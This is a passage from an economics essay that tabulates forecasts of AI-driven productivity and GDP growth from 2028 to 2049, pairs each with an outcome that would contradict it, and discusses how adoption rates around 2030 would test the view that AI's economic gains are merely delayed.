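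| Early 2028 | British executives' first three-year forecast: AI raises productivity by 1.5% | Executives report almost no gain |
| Start of 2030 | Substantial scenario of Korinek and colleagues: 40% use and 5.4% GDP growth | Use reaches 40%, but growth is still about 2% |
| 2034 | Jessica Wachter's later date for productivity gains from AI | Productivity grows no faster than before the boom |
| 2036–2041 | Moll and Imas: growth of 4–5% in advanced economies | Growth is still about 2% |
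| 2045–2049 | Median economist surveyed by Karger and colleagues: TFP growth of 1.5% | TFP growth is still about 1% |

The row for 2030 describes a scenario, not a prediction, but it is the most useful row because it combines output with adoption. If people use AI for 40 percent of what it can do by then and growth has not changed, slow adoption cannot explain why. Supporters of the delay view could still say that firms are reorganising, but company records should then show staff spending a lot of time on retraining and redesigning work. If use is still close to 10 percent in 2030, a large delayed gain remains possible, but the forecasts of fast adoption will have been wrong.

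Large early gains would also count against some versions of the delay view. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, so growth above 5 percent in 2029 would be strong evidence against their view if it came from using AI rather than from building data centres.
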